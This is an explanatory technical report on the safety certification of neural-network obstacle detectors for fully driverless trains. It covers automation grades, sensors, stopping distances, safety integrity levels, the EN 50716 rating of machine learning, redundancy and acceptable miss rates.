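# Certifying machine-learned obstacle detection for fully driverless trains

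## What a driverless train must detect and how rail safety is approved

A fully driverless train runs with no staff on board, not even someone to take charge in an emergency. Metros have run such trains for decades on track that outsiders cannot reach. On an ordinary railway line, people walk across the track, cars stall on level crossings and trees fall on the line, and the driver watches for all of this. Without a driver, a technical system has to do the watching, which rail engineers call obstacle detection. The system consists of cameras and other sensors at the front of the train, and software that reports whether something dangerous is on the track ahead or close to it.

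Most of the detectors now in development rely on neural networks. These are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from numbers a computer has fitted to example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Rail safety approval developed around written rules, which let an engineer trace each function back to a requirement and check it. Nobody has yet settled what should replace that check when the software is learned. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train manufacturer Alstom, say that as a result railways currently use AI only in functions that safety does not depend on.

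### Grades of automation

The rail industry grades automation by the tasks that people still do, on a scale from grade of automation (GoA) 0 to GoA 4. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out who performs each task at each grade.

| Task | GoA 0 | GoA 1 | GoA 2 | GoA 3 | GoA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route and separation from other trains | Human | System | System | System | System |
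| Safe speed | Human | System | System | System | System |
| Driving and braking | Human | Human | System | System | System |
| Watching the track for obstacles and people | Human | Human | Human | System | System |
| Doors and boarding | Human | Human | Human | Human | System |
| Emergencies and degraded operation | Human | Human | Human | Human | System |

The first two rows of the table list old technology. An interlocking locks switches and signals so that two trains cannot get conflicting routes, and train protection applies the brakes when a train goes too fast or passes the point where its permission to move ends. This equipment keeps trains away from one another but generally does not detect obstacles such as fallen trees.

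At GoA 2 the train drives itself between stations, and the driver starts it, handles the doors and watches the track ahead. At GoA 3 nobody has to watch the track. An attendant still travels on the train and can take over the driving, according to *Safe.trAIn*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. At GoA 4 there is no attendant, and only a control centre can intervene.

### Sealed metros and open railways

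Automated metros date from 1981. The International Association of Public Transport's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (UITP, 2025) counts 2,279 km of GoA 4 metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. These lines did not need a machine that could recognise a person on the rails, because their builders had kept people off the track. The international safety standard for driverless urban trains, *Railway applications* (IEC, 2009), covers only trains on an exclusive guideway and lists physical barriers along the track among the safeguards. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) observes that designers of such lines can neglect the problem of unexpected obstacles.

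Trains on an open railway, meaning a line that people, animals, vehicles and debris can reach, face obstacles as road vehicles do but cannot steer around them. In *The transit world is where innovation goes to die*, an Associated Press story published by Fortune in October 2026, Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that advocates transit automation, argued that a road vehicle with obstacles coming at it should be much harder to automate than a fixed-rail system. That is fair for an elevated line such as Honolulu's, which already runs without drivers, but it does not apply to an open railway.

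Railways could in principle fence off all their track, but Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, written at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, considers this economically unjustifiable for main lines. European rules allow an applicant to argue that a new system is as safe as a comparable one already in service, but Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that a metro in a protected environment is not comparable enough for a main-line railway to rely on its safety record.

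Tagiew lists the obstacles a train may meet as other rail vehicles, buffer stops, pedestrians, cars, large animals, trees, rocks, floods and fires, and adds that an obstacle may also hang from the overhead wire. From European Union figures for 2021, Tagiew estimates that roughly 70% of fatal accidents are collisions with a person and roughly 24% are collisions with a car. Those figures exclude suicides, which number more than 2,000 a year.

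Thomas and Conrad give three typical safety goals for a detector. It must recognise dangerous objects inside the clearance envelope, the space the train needs to pass. It must recognise people who are there unintentionally, or who stand near enough for the rush of air around the train to pull them in. It must also not trigger emergency braking without cause.

### From the sensor to the brake

No single sensor is good at everything. A camera produces a detailed image but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance precisely by timing the echoes of laser pulses, but only within the range from which enough echoes return. Radar times the echoes of radio waves instead. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025) describes how AutomatedTrain, a German project on driverless stabling, combines sensors. The project uses lidar for its fine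 spatial resolution and long-range radar because rain and snow hardly disturb it, along with colour cameras, infrared cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) documents a detector on a Dutch passenger train that ran in 2025 with a safety driver aboard. The detector's main sensor was a stereo camera, which is two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and software converts the shift into a distance.

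The neural network draws a box around each object it finds in the image and assigns the box to one of four classes: person, train, buffer stop or road vehicle. A tracking program then follows each box from image to image, predicting where it should appear next. This compensates for single images in which the network misses an object or reports one that is not there. Next, the software combines each box with the distance measurement to calculate the object's position relative to the front of the train.

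A person the system has located 50 m ahead and 3 m to the left is not necessarily an obstacle, because they may be standing on a platform. Railways often have several tracks side by side, and on a curve the neighbouring track can lie straight ahead of the camera. The software must therefore work out which track the train will follow, a task that *Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning* (2024) calls ego-path detection. Tagiew notes that on a distant curve, a slight error in distance determines whether an object is judged to be inside or outside the clearance envelope.

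A driverless train can find its path by vision. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a network from the German research project safe.trAIn that marks every pixel of the camera image as track or not track. The Dutch prototype also used a learned model to estimate the track's course as far as the first switch.

The other way is to use a digital map. Gordon Isaac, who led the map work in AutomatedTrain, explains in Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Digital Maps for Railway Operations* (2026) that the map holds the exact position and dimensions of tracks, signals, masts and platforms. If the train can locate itself on the map, its software can compute where its track runs well before the camera can see it clearly. The map also lists objects that belong beside the line, so that a signpost close to the rails does not set off the brakes.

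Relying on a map makes the map itself a safety component. Surveyors build it from dense lidar scans, as Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Creating digital maps for highly and fully automated driving* (2025) describes, and engineers must then interpret the scans to extract objects. Isaac warns that errors from the successive processing steps add up. Maps also go out of date. Maintenance work altered the infrastructure during the Dutch tests, and the team had to spend time validating and correcting its data.

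The last step is a decision about braking. The Dutch system sorts objects into zones. An object between the rails or within half a metre of the track sets a point at which the train must stop, and an object up to 1.5 m from the track lowers the speed limit. The system directly requests full service braking if an obstacle is less than 15 m ahead or if the detector reports a malfunction.

That last rule follows an old principle of railway engineering, that a broken device should stop the train. It does not protect against a working detector that misses a person, because the detector then reports a clear track and signals no fault.

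### The range a detector needs

A train has two possible reactions to an obstacle, the brake and the horn. It avoids the collision only by coming to a complete stop, as CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, from the European Union's research information service, puts it, so the detector has to work at distances beyond the stopping distance. That distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

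where v is the speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the train covers before it starts to slow down. The second is the braking itself, and because it contains the square of the speed, it soon dwarfs the first. With an illustrative delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the figures are:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
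|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 11 m | 22 m | 33 m |
| 40 km/h | 22 m | 88 m | 110 m |
| 80 km/h | 44 m | 353 m | 397 m |
| 120 km/h | 67 m | 794 m | 860 m |
| 160 km/h | 89 m | 1,411 m | 1,500 m |

Sensor range falls far short of the distance in the table's bottom row. In *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring*, Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues (2025) write that trains need a detection range of more than 1 km, whereas the typical braking distance for cars is 70 m. They give lidar a range of 250 to 500 m, and their own camera-based detector worked on objects up to 250 m away. Under the table's assumptions, 250 m is enough for a train travelling at about 60 km/h.

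The Dutch detector had an even shorter range, with its stereo camera consistently detecting a person at up to 50 m in good daylight. Braakman and colleagues assumed a 1-second delay and braking at 1.1 m/s², the train's maximum, and concluded that the system covered speeds up to 34 km/h. With the more cautious values in the table, the limit drops to about 25 km/h. Both figures are above the 20 km/h limit in the Dutch shunting yard, which is the main reason developers begin with depots and stabling, where trains move slowly and carry no passengers.

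Human drivers on fast lines also typically notice obstacles too late to stop. Tagiew collected measurements of the distances at which drivers notice things on the track. The median was 240 m for a person by day, 300 m for a car by day, and less than 60 m for either at night. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 130 km/h needs 652 m to stop, even with no delay, so a driver who brakes for a stranded car at 300 m still hits it at about 95 km/h. Tagiew therefore treats detection on fast lines as a way to limit damage. Someone in the car may hear the horn from up to 350 m away and get out, and any reduction in speed makes the crash less severe. Even a late detection has some value, which complicates scoring a detector simply as right or wrong.

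### Training, misses and false alarms

According to Thomas and Conrad, the reason to use a learned component is that the task is hard to put into formal rules. Nobody can write down what every person looks like from every angle, in rain, half hidden by a mast, but it is much easier to supply examples.

Training begins with images in which people have drawn a box round each object and named it. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less arbitrary. It produces its own boxes for an image, a formula measures how far these are from the human ones, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the two sets of boxes mostly agree. Developers hope the network's boxes will also be right on images it has never processed, and they hold some images back to check. Dominguez Sanchez and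 colleagues used a public railway dataset of 1,534 labelled frames, with 70% for training, 15% for validation (comparing versions of the design) and 15% for a final test. The Dutch team trained on 8,835 images and validated on 600.

These numbers affect safety as directly as the program code does. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the safety of such a function depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as on the software. A program with no coding errors may still fail to detect a person lying down if no training image shows one.

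A detector can miss an obstacle and report a clear track (a false negative), or report an obstacle on a clear track (a false alarm, or false positive). Gleirscher and colleagues treat a miss as the top-level hazard of the detection function. Braakman and colleagues rank misses as the more severe error and give false alarms medium severity, since false alarms disrupt operation without hurting anyone.

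A network attaches a confidence score to each box, and developers set the score above which a box counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A detector that always reported an obstacle would miss nothing, but it would keep the train from ever moving.

False alarms have to be very rare because, as Tagiew explains, the track is almost always clear, so nearly every image could produce one. The Dutch stereo camera took ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At that rate, a false detection in one image in 10,000 would cause three or four false alarms an hour if tracking did not filter them out. On many main-line trains, an emergency stop cannot be interrupted once it begins, and it delays the trains behind.

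### Safety integrity levels

Railways express how dependable a safety function must be as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a band of tolerable hazard rates, the highest acceptable frequencies of a dangerous failure of the function per hour of operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the rates below, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

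| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking is SIL 4 and the door control is SIL 3. Projects have so far aimed lower for obstacle detection. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reported in 2025 that AutomatedTrain's combination of sensors could "conceptually" meet SIL 1, and called this a first in Europe.

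Hourly rates suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that a fault in the design, code or training recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Rail software standards therefore set stricter development methods for each higher level, on the reasoning that careful work leaves fewer faults. A trained network's misses are also systematic, since the network gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same image.

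Lefebvre Renard and colleagues remark that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99%, far below what the SIL table requires. The gap is probably real, but accuracy is a share of cases, while the SIL table gives hazard rates in failures per hour. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of how often obstacles appear.

### The safety case and the roles in approval

An applicant for approval gathers the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the train will stop for a person on the track at up to 40 km/h in daylight. Engineers divide this into narrower claims until each one rests on something an outsider can inspect, such as a test record, a calculation or a hazard analysis. Fraunhofer IKS, which led this work in safe.trAIn, drew the argument as a diagram in Goal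 Structuring Notation, a standard format.

In the European Union, three parties share the work of safety approval. The manufacturer, or the railway company that wants to introduce the change, identifies the hazards, shows how it controls each one and writes the safety case. An independent assessment body that had no part in the design examines this work and reports on whether the risk management was sound. The safety authority then decides whether to authorise the vehicle. This is the European Union Agency for Railways for vehicles that run in several member states; for a vehicle that stays in one country, the applicant can choose between the Agency and the national authority. The authority reviews the file and the assessor's report but does not normally repeat the tests, so the decision depends heavily on the assessor's competence. For a learned component, that competence must include machine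 learning.

The manufacturer and the assessor work from a European regulation, the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment. It gives three grounds for accepting a risk: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in use, or an explicit estimate of the risk. Tagiew found in 2023 that no standard existed for perception systems that replace the driver, which ruled out the first ground. Two years later, Thomas and Conrad still found no accepted rules for safety-critical learned systems. The second ground would require a comparison with a human driver, whose performance is difficult to measure. In safe.trAIn, the German inspection organisations known as TÜVs tried out the assessor's role by assessing the project's safety concept, although no train was being submitted for authorisation.

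## Rail software standards and where a trained network fails them

Railways normally accept safety software because its developers followed a recognised code of practice. For signalling and on-board equipment in Europe, that code is a family of standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. The standards prescribe how to specify, write and check a program. Much of this has no equivalent when a program's behaviour comes from training.

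### What the three standards cover

EN 50126 covers the whole system. Under it, engineers identify the hazards, assess the risks, decide what the safeguards must achieve and assign an integrity level to each safety function. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronics for signalling and prescribes the contents of the safety case. EN 50716 covers software, replacing EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for trains. Its foreword gave countries until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The European Union listed EN 50716 in its Official Journal in March 2025, so authorities presume that software developed to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

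The five levels of software integrity in EN 50716 are basic integrity, which is the lowest, and SIL 1 to SIL 4. The new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), reserves basic integrity for functions unrelated to safety and for safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour (about one failure every 11 years) or higher. EN 50716 prescribes one set of methods for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

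Software earns these levels through the way it is developed and checked, not through a measured failure rate. The introduction to EN 50716 acknowledges that there is no known way to prove a safety program of any real complexity free of faults. An interlocking program earns SIL 4 because its developers used the methods prescribed for that level and other people checked their work. It does not have to run for 11,000 years without a dangerous failure. A trained network therefore has to meet the same kind of process requirements, whatever its error rate.

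### A braking rule from requirement to test

The Dutch prototype that Braakman and colleagues tested requests full service braking if an obstacle is less than 15 m ahead or if the detector reports a malfunction. This rule is simple enough to follow through the whole process. The steps below illustrate what EN 50716 requires and are not a record of how the Dutch team worked.

A requirements manager first writes the rule as a software requirement. EN 50716 requires the wording to be complete, precise, verifiable and traceable to the system requirement it came from. "Less than 15 m" passes because it settles what happens at exactly 15 m, which "close to the train" would not. A tester then uses the requirement to specify the test inputs, the expected output for each and the criteria for success.

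A designer assigns the requirement to a component with two inputs and one output, and a programmer writes the code:

```
if distance < 15 or malfunction:
    brake = true
else:
    brake = false
```

The team records which requirement these lines fulfil and which tests check them, a practice called traceability. An assessor can then find the code that meets a given requirement, or the reason a given line of code exists. If the programmer had added an exception for speeds below 5 km/h, a reviewer would find no requirement behind it, and the team would have to delete the exception or justify it.

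The tester cannot try every distance. EN 50716 instead recommends dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and testing at least one value from each class as well as values at the boundaries.

| Distance | Malfunction reported | Expected result | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | No | Brake | All short distances |
| 50 m | No | No braking | All long distances |
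| 14.9 m | No | Brake | Just inside the boundary |
| 15.0 m | No | No braking | Exactly on the boundary |
| 50 m | Yes | Brake | The malfunction signal |

Coverage measures how thorough the tests are. Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that have been tested, and structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. The first two tests in the table run every line and take both branches of the "if", but neither checks the malfunction signal. Compound condition coverage is a stricter measure that requires the last test as well, because each condition joined by the "or" must be tested. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, testers should either combine branch coverage with a stricter measure of this kind or cover every path through the code.

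Requirements coverage and structural coverage expose opposite mistakes. If the programmer forgets the malfunction condition, the tests can still run every line of code, but the last test in the table fails. If the programmer leaves in a workshop mode that disables the brake, all five tests may pass, but structural coverage reveals lines that no test has run.

Finally, a verifier reads the code and may use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. With only four lines to check, the verifier can be certain of the result at every distance, including untested ones.

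### The same process with a trained network

The braking rule depends on another part of the software to report obstacles. If a neural network does this, it might be required to report every person inside the clearance envelope up to 250 m ahead. A designer has to break that requirement down until a programmer can write code for each piece, but this is impossible because most of the detailed requirement exists only in the labelled training images.

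Part of the detector still fits the standard. EN 50716's guidance on machine learning treats the untrained model and the training algorithm as ordinary software, which developers must write to the required integrity level. The same probably applies to the software of the computer that runs the trained network. Thomas and Conrad agree that engineers can trace and verify requirements on the computing platform and the implementation of the algorithm in the usual way. An assessor can check the line of code that multiplies an input by a parameter, but not whether the parameter has the right value.

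Thomas and Conrad divide the difficulties into three problems, following a 2021 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues of learned software in safety-critical systems.

**Traceability.** A network's behaviour is spread across many parameters, each of which can influence the result for many different images. Nobody can name the requirement that a particular parameter fulfils, so reviewers also cannot find behaviour that should not be there. Suppose a network has learned to ignore people standing beside a signal mast because the training images showed only equipment there. A reviewer could find and delete a stray exception in a hand-written braking rule, but no single line of the network contains this mistake.

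**Coverage.** Requirements coverage breaks down because the training data contain the detailed requirements only implicitly, so the tester has no list to work through. Structural coverage breaks down because it is far too easy to achieve. In many networks, most of the work consists of repeating one calculation:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A trained network calculates each output in a layer as a weighted sum of values from the image or the previous layer, plus a constant. The weights and constants are its parameters. The program repeats this calculation layer by layer, so every image passes through the same loops and uses practically every parameter. The only decision is whether the sum is negative, in which case the output is zero, and both cases occur among the millions of sums for one image. One random photograph of an empty track can therefore run nearly all the code and take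 both sides of nearly every branch. A tester who uses full structural coverage as the stopping point could stop after that photograph, without testing any images of people.

The braking rule contains a parameter too, the number 15, and structural coverage does not check it either. If the programmer had typed 20, the tests at 10 m and 50 m would still pass. The test at 15.0 m would fail, and the tester knew to include it because the requirement specifies that boundary. No requirement specifies a network's boundary between images with a person and images without one. Testing one example from each equivalence class is also unreliable for a network, because a network that detects one person in a red coat may miss another.

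Thomas and Conrad report that there is no universally accepted way to measure structural coverage for a learned component. EN 50716 permits other coverage criteria if the developer can justify them, so the standard would allow a better measure if researchers agreed on one.

**Verification.** People cannot read a trained model and judge whether it is accurate and consistent. Static analysis does not help much either. EN 50716 recommends small components, structured control flow and few possible paths, but the code that runs a network can have all of these and would pass such checks with any parameters, even random ones. Thomas and Conrad are more hopeful about verification than about the other two problems, because tests on sets of images can meet some of the objectives.

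Classing the parameters as data would not avoid these problems, because there is nothing to compare them with. Rail software often consists of a general program and application data that adapt it to a place, such as the track layout of a particular station, and the standards have separate rules for preparing such data. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) examined those rules as they stood in EN 50128. The data had to be complete, correct and compatible with the application, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the standard highly recommended formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the data are correct. An engineer can compare a signal's position in the data with the actual signal beside the track, but a network's parameter does not describe any object outside the network.

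As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirements, training images and tests. This would restore some traceability and most of the requirements coverage, but not the structural coverage. They also suggest using explanation methods to identify which parts of the network contribute to meeting each requirement. This link would be weaker than the one between the braking rule and its code, because a part of the network that has responded to people in fog may not respond to the next one.

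With such measures and good training data, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach roughly basic integrity, or possibly an initial safety integrity level. They consider this too low for most safety-critical uses unless the surrounding system adds protection, such as a redundant channel.

### How EN 50716 rates machine learning

An annex to EN 50716 lists development techniques and rates each for every integrity level. Table A.3, on software architecture, includes a line for artificial intelligence and machine learning. The selection below shows that line alongside some of the techniques used on the braking rule.

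| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Static analysis | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Statement coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branch coverage | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

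The entry for machine learning is "-" at basic integrity, which means the standard makes no recommendation for or against it, and "NR" at each level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. "NR" means "positively Not Recommended", which is a strong warning but not a ban. A developer who uses an NR technique must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or in a document the plan refers to.

The developer also risks rejection by the assessor. An assessor must accept the combinations of techniques approved in the annex and may check only that the developer applied them correctly. If the developer justifies a different combination, the assessor may accept or reject it. A company could therefore spend years on a learned detector without knowing whether the assessor will accept its justification.

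Traceability may be a harder obstacle than the "NR" rating. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, a developer can replace a highly recommended technique by justifying an alternative. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, traceability is mandatory, and the definition of "mandatory" does not allow such a substitution. The tables therefore leave more room for a learned component at SIL 1 than at the levels usual for interlockings and door controls. AutomatedTrain considers SIL 1 conceptually within reach of its combined sensors.

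The unfavourable rating predates EN 50716. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) found that EN 50128 accepted artificial intelligence only at SIL 0, then the lowest level, for tasks such as fault prediction and maintenance support. The standard did not recommend it at any higher level. EN 50716 kept that position and added an explanation. Thomas and Conrad criticise it for still giving no guidance on when developers may use machine learning or how to certify it. They consider the car industry more advanced because it has a specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800.

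### Four unsolved challenges

Clause C.3.3 of EN 50716 explains why, and names four challenges. According to the clause, nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, will solve them.

The training data must be sufficiently complete and accurate. Without full written requirements, developers have no specification to check the data's completeness against. The data must cover enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent. On an open railway, the developer therefore has to estimate how often something will appear that nobody thought to include in the data.

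Verifying the trained software raises largely the same coverage and verification problems described above. Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained network, so testers can neither know how much their tests cover nor fill the gaps with static analysis.

The third challenge is validation, which checks that the software does the job people need it to do. A network is useful because it generalises, giving sensible answers for images its developers did not specify in advance, but this also makes it difficult to establish that it has learned the right function. Suppose nearly everyone on the track in the training images is a maintenance worker in an orange vest. The network could then score well by detecting orange vests, and it would also pass the test if the test images came from the same worksites.

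The last challenge is adversarial attacks and missing causality. A small change to an image, sometimes chosen by an attacker, can completely change how a network classifies an object. The clause attributes this partly to networks learning statistical correlations and not causes. The weakness matters even if nobody attacks the train, because an unlucky combination of shadow and dirt on the lens could have the same effect.

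According to the clause, no generally recognised good practice exists yet, so an applicant cannot cite a code of practice for these four problems.

### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 that deals almost entirely with AI. It adds no technical requirements and is meant to clear up misunderstandings about the existing ones. CENELEC explains that it is difficult to relax the rules because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway systems.

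The draft's main clarification is that Table A.3 applies to the architecture of run-time functions, meaning software that works while the railway is operating. The table does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data. New guidance covers generative AI that drafts code, test cases or documentation. If a tool runs in the cloud and its model keeps changing, developers should record the version they used and consider keeping a local copy so that they can reproduce the result years later.

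A developer could thus use an AI tool to write the braking rule. The result would still be four readable lines that a reviewer could trace and test like any others. An obstacle detector, however, is a run-time function, so it keeps the "NR" rating.

The draft repeats the four challenges with only small changes of wording, and it keeps the judgement that nobody can be confident of solving them. It drops the 2023 text's statement that AI components were limited to industries that don't require rigorous software verification.

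CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment on the draft amendment. No outcome appears to have been published, and the catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication forecast for 25 April 2027. The 2023 text applies until the amendment is published, and the amendment would not change the rating.

### Why redundancy does not cure design faults

Railway engineers have long built dependable systems by duplicating less dependable parts, and EN 50129 includes rules for this. Electronic components fail at random, for instance when a connection breaks. If two computers perform the same task and a comparator stops the train whenever their results differ, a failure in one is dangerous only if the other fails in the same way before the system has detected the first failure and reached a safe state.

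Suppose that each computer fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the system needs up to one hour, T, to detect a failure and stop the train. If the failures are independent, the rate of dangerous double failures is approximately

2λ²T = 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about one in 570,000 years, which is better than SIL 4 requires, although neither computer alone quite reaches SIL 1.

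The result depends on the two computers failing independently. CENELEC calls it a common cause failure when a single cause disables several items that would otherwise count as independent. If 1% of each computer's dangerous failures came from causes that made both fail at once, these shared failures would occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the calculated rate. That would lower the pair from SIL 4 to about SIL 2.

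Two computers running the same program share any design fault in it, so they give the same wrong answer to the same input and the comparator detects no disagreement. EN 50129 therefore relies on careful development to prevent systematic faults, which it treats separately from random ones. Duplicating a neural network has the same limitation as duplicating any other program. If both copies receive an image in which the network misses a person, both report a clear track.

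Engineers can use two different designs, a defence known as diversity. For conventional software, EN 50716 highly recommends diversity at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but it warns that separately written versions "too often fail on the same inputs" and that there is no effective method for assessing how diverse two designs are. Diversity can support a safety argument, but the developer cannot multiply the two failure rates as if the designs were independent.

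The 2026 edition of EN 50129, on which CENELEC completed the vote in March 2026, does not appear to change this. Its November 2024 draft lists the significant changes since 2018, including new material on reusing existing systems, safety-related tools, cybersecurity and electrical insulation, but nothing on machine learning or on crediting redundancy against design faults. The annex on managing faults still covers the independence of items and defence against systematic faults in separate parts. For software, the draft refers developers to EN 50716, where machine learning is not recommended at any safety integrity level.

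## Setting the safety target: how many obstacles may be missed

Even a good detector will miss some obstacles, so an applicant for approval needs a figure for how many misses are acceptable. European law prescribes how to argue that a risk is acceptable but gives no figure for obstacle detection. Projects that have made this argument state their targets in different units, and the targets can differ by a factor of several thousand even when converted to the same unit.

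### Three grounds for accepting a risk

The procedure, called the Common Safety Method, comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It applies in full to significant changes that affect safety. The company proposing a change judges its significance by criteria such as the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty of the change and the difficulty of reversing it. In their contribution to Oetting and Milius (2023), *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, Braband, Kinas and colleagues consider driverless operation on German main lines a significant change. For such a change, the company must list the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable on one of three grounds.

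The first ground is a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. The rules must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the assessor must accept a reason for using them. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis. No such code exists yet for learned obstacle detection, but Thomas and Conrad suggest that some existing railway rules could apply alongside an explicit risk estimate.

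A company can also compare the new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use. The reference must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Driverless metros do not meet the last two requirements on an open railway, but Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the reference. The regulation requires only similarity, and they report a consensus that a colour camera is similar to the human eye. For a detector with less eye-like sensors, the applicant would have to show at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two grounds. Tagiew and Balaji conclude that someone has to measure human performance in either case.

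The remaining ground is explicit risk estimation, in which the company estimates how often a hazard will cause harm and how severely. For failures of technical systems, the regulation sets two design targets. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, meaning one that typically affects many people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷. A train hitting a pedestrian is a critical accident, while a passenger train derailing on a fallen rock could be a catastrophic one. A detector that fails while the track is empty harms nobody, so a realistic estimate must also include how often obstacles appear.

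The estimate also depends on what else could prevent the accident. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), a study for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, took independent safeguards into account when setting integrity levels for automated driving. For example, train protection slows the train if the driving software goes too fast. Even with such safeguards, the study could not confirm the designers' assumption that basic integrity was enough for the driving module. It left perception to another team, but the same reasoning does little to relax the requirements for an obstacle detector. Fences and level-crossing barriers keep many obstacles away, but if the detector misses a person who is already on the track, usually no other system will stop the train.

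The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned the ATO-RISK project to determine acceptable risks for driverless main-line trains. Braband and colleagues explain that Germany lacked the data to estimate the many probabilities that a fully numerical analysis requires. The project instead used a risk score matrix from a German standard. For each way a function could fail, analysts chose a class of accident from descriptions of typical events, considered which safeguards might prevent it and derived a safety requirement. The accident classes assume a severe but credible outcome rather than the average one. As a check, other analysts estimated the probability of human error in today's operation and compared the results.

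### Targets for obstacle detection

| Origin | Target | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and colleagues, following Rangra and colleagues | 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 3) | Freight trains at up to 120 km/h |
| Braband and colleagues | SIL 1 to SIL 3, depending on the function | Automated driving functions on main lines |
| safe.trAIn | 1% of obstacles missed | Driverless regional trains |

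Gleirscher and colleagues took their figure from a 2018 analysis by Rangra and colleagues. The justification is that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. This applies to people on the train, but a pedestrian or motorist on the track is in as much danger from either. The regulation's target for critical accidents is a better argument for the same figure. Gleirscher and colleagues add that ATO-RISK also arrived at SIL 3 as the strictest level and described conditions in which a lower level might be enough. They expect official targets to be no stricter when they come.

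According to Thomas and Conrad, Braband and colleagues arrived at safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The level depends on the function and the operating situation, so no single level applies to every detector.

The safe.trAIn project set a target per obstacle. Its aim was a system "overall as good as driver", which the project translated into a 1% probability of failure on demand. This is the share of occasions needing a function on which the function fails. Marc Zeller of Siemens explained the choice of unit in a keynote in April 2025: regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The figure of 1% draws on ATO-RISK and further analysis by the project, which calculated the probability from recall, a standard measure in machine learning:

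recall = obstacles detected / (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

A detector that finds 990 of 1,000 obstacles has a recall of 99% and just meets the target. Recall depends on what counts as one obstacle and what counts as a detection. A camera may take hundreds of images of the same person as the train approaches, and the train may still stop in time if the network misses the person in some of them. Detecting someone at 20 m is too late if the train needs 400 m to stop. safe.trAIn therefore planned to evaluate recall over a set of scenarios, using its definitions of the safety functions to decide which obstacles counted as detected or missed.

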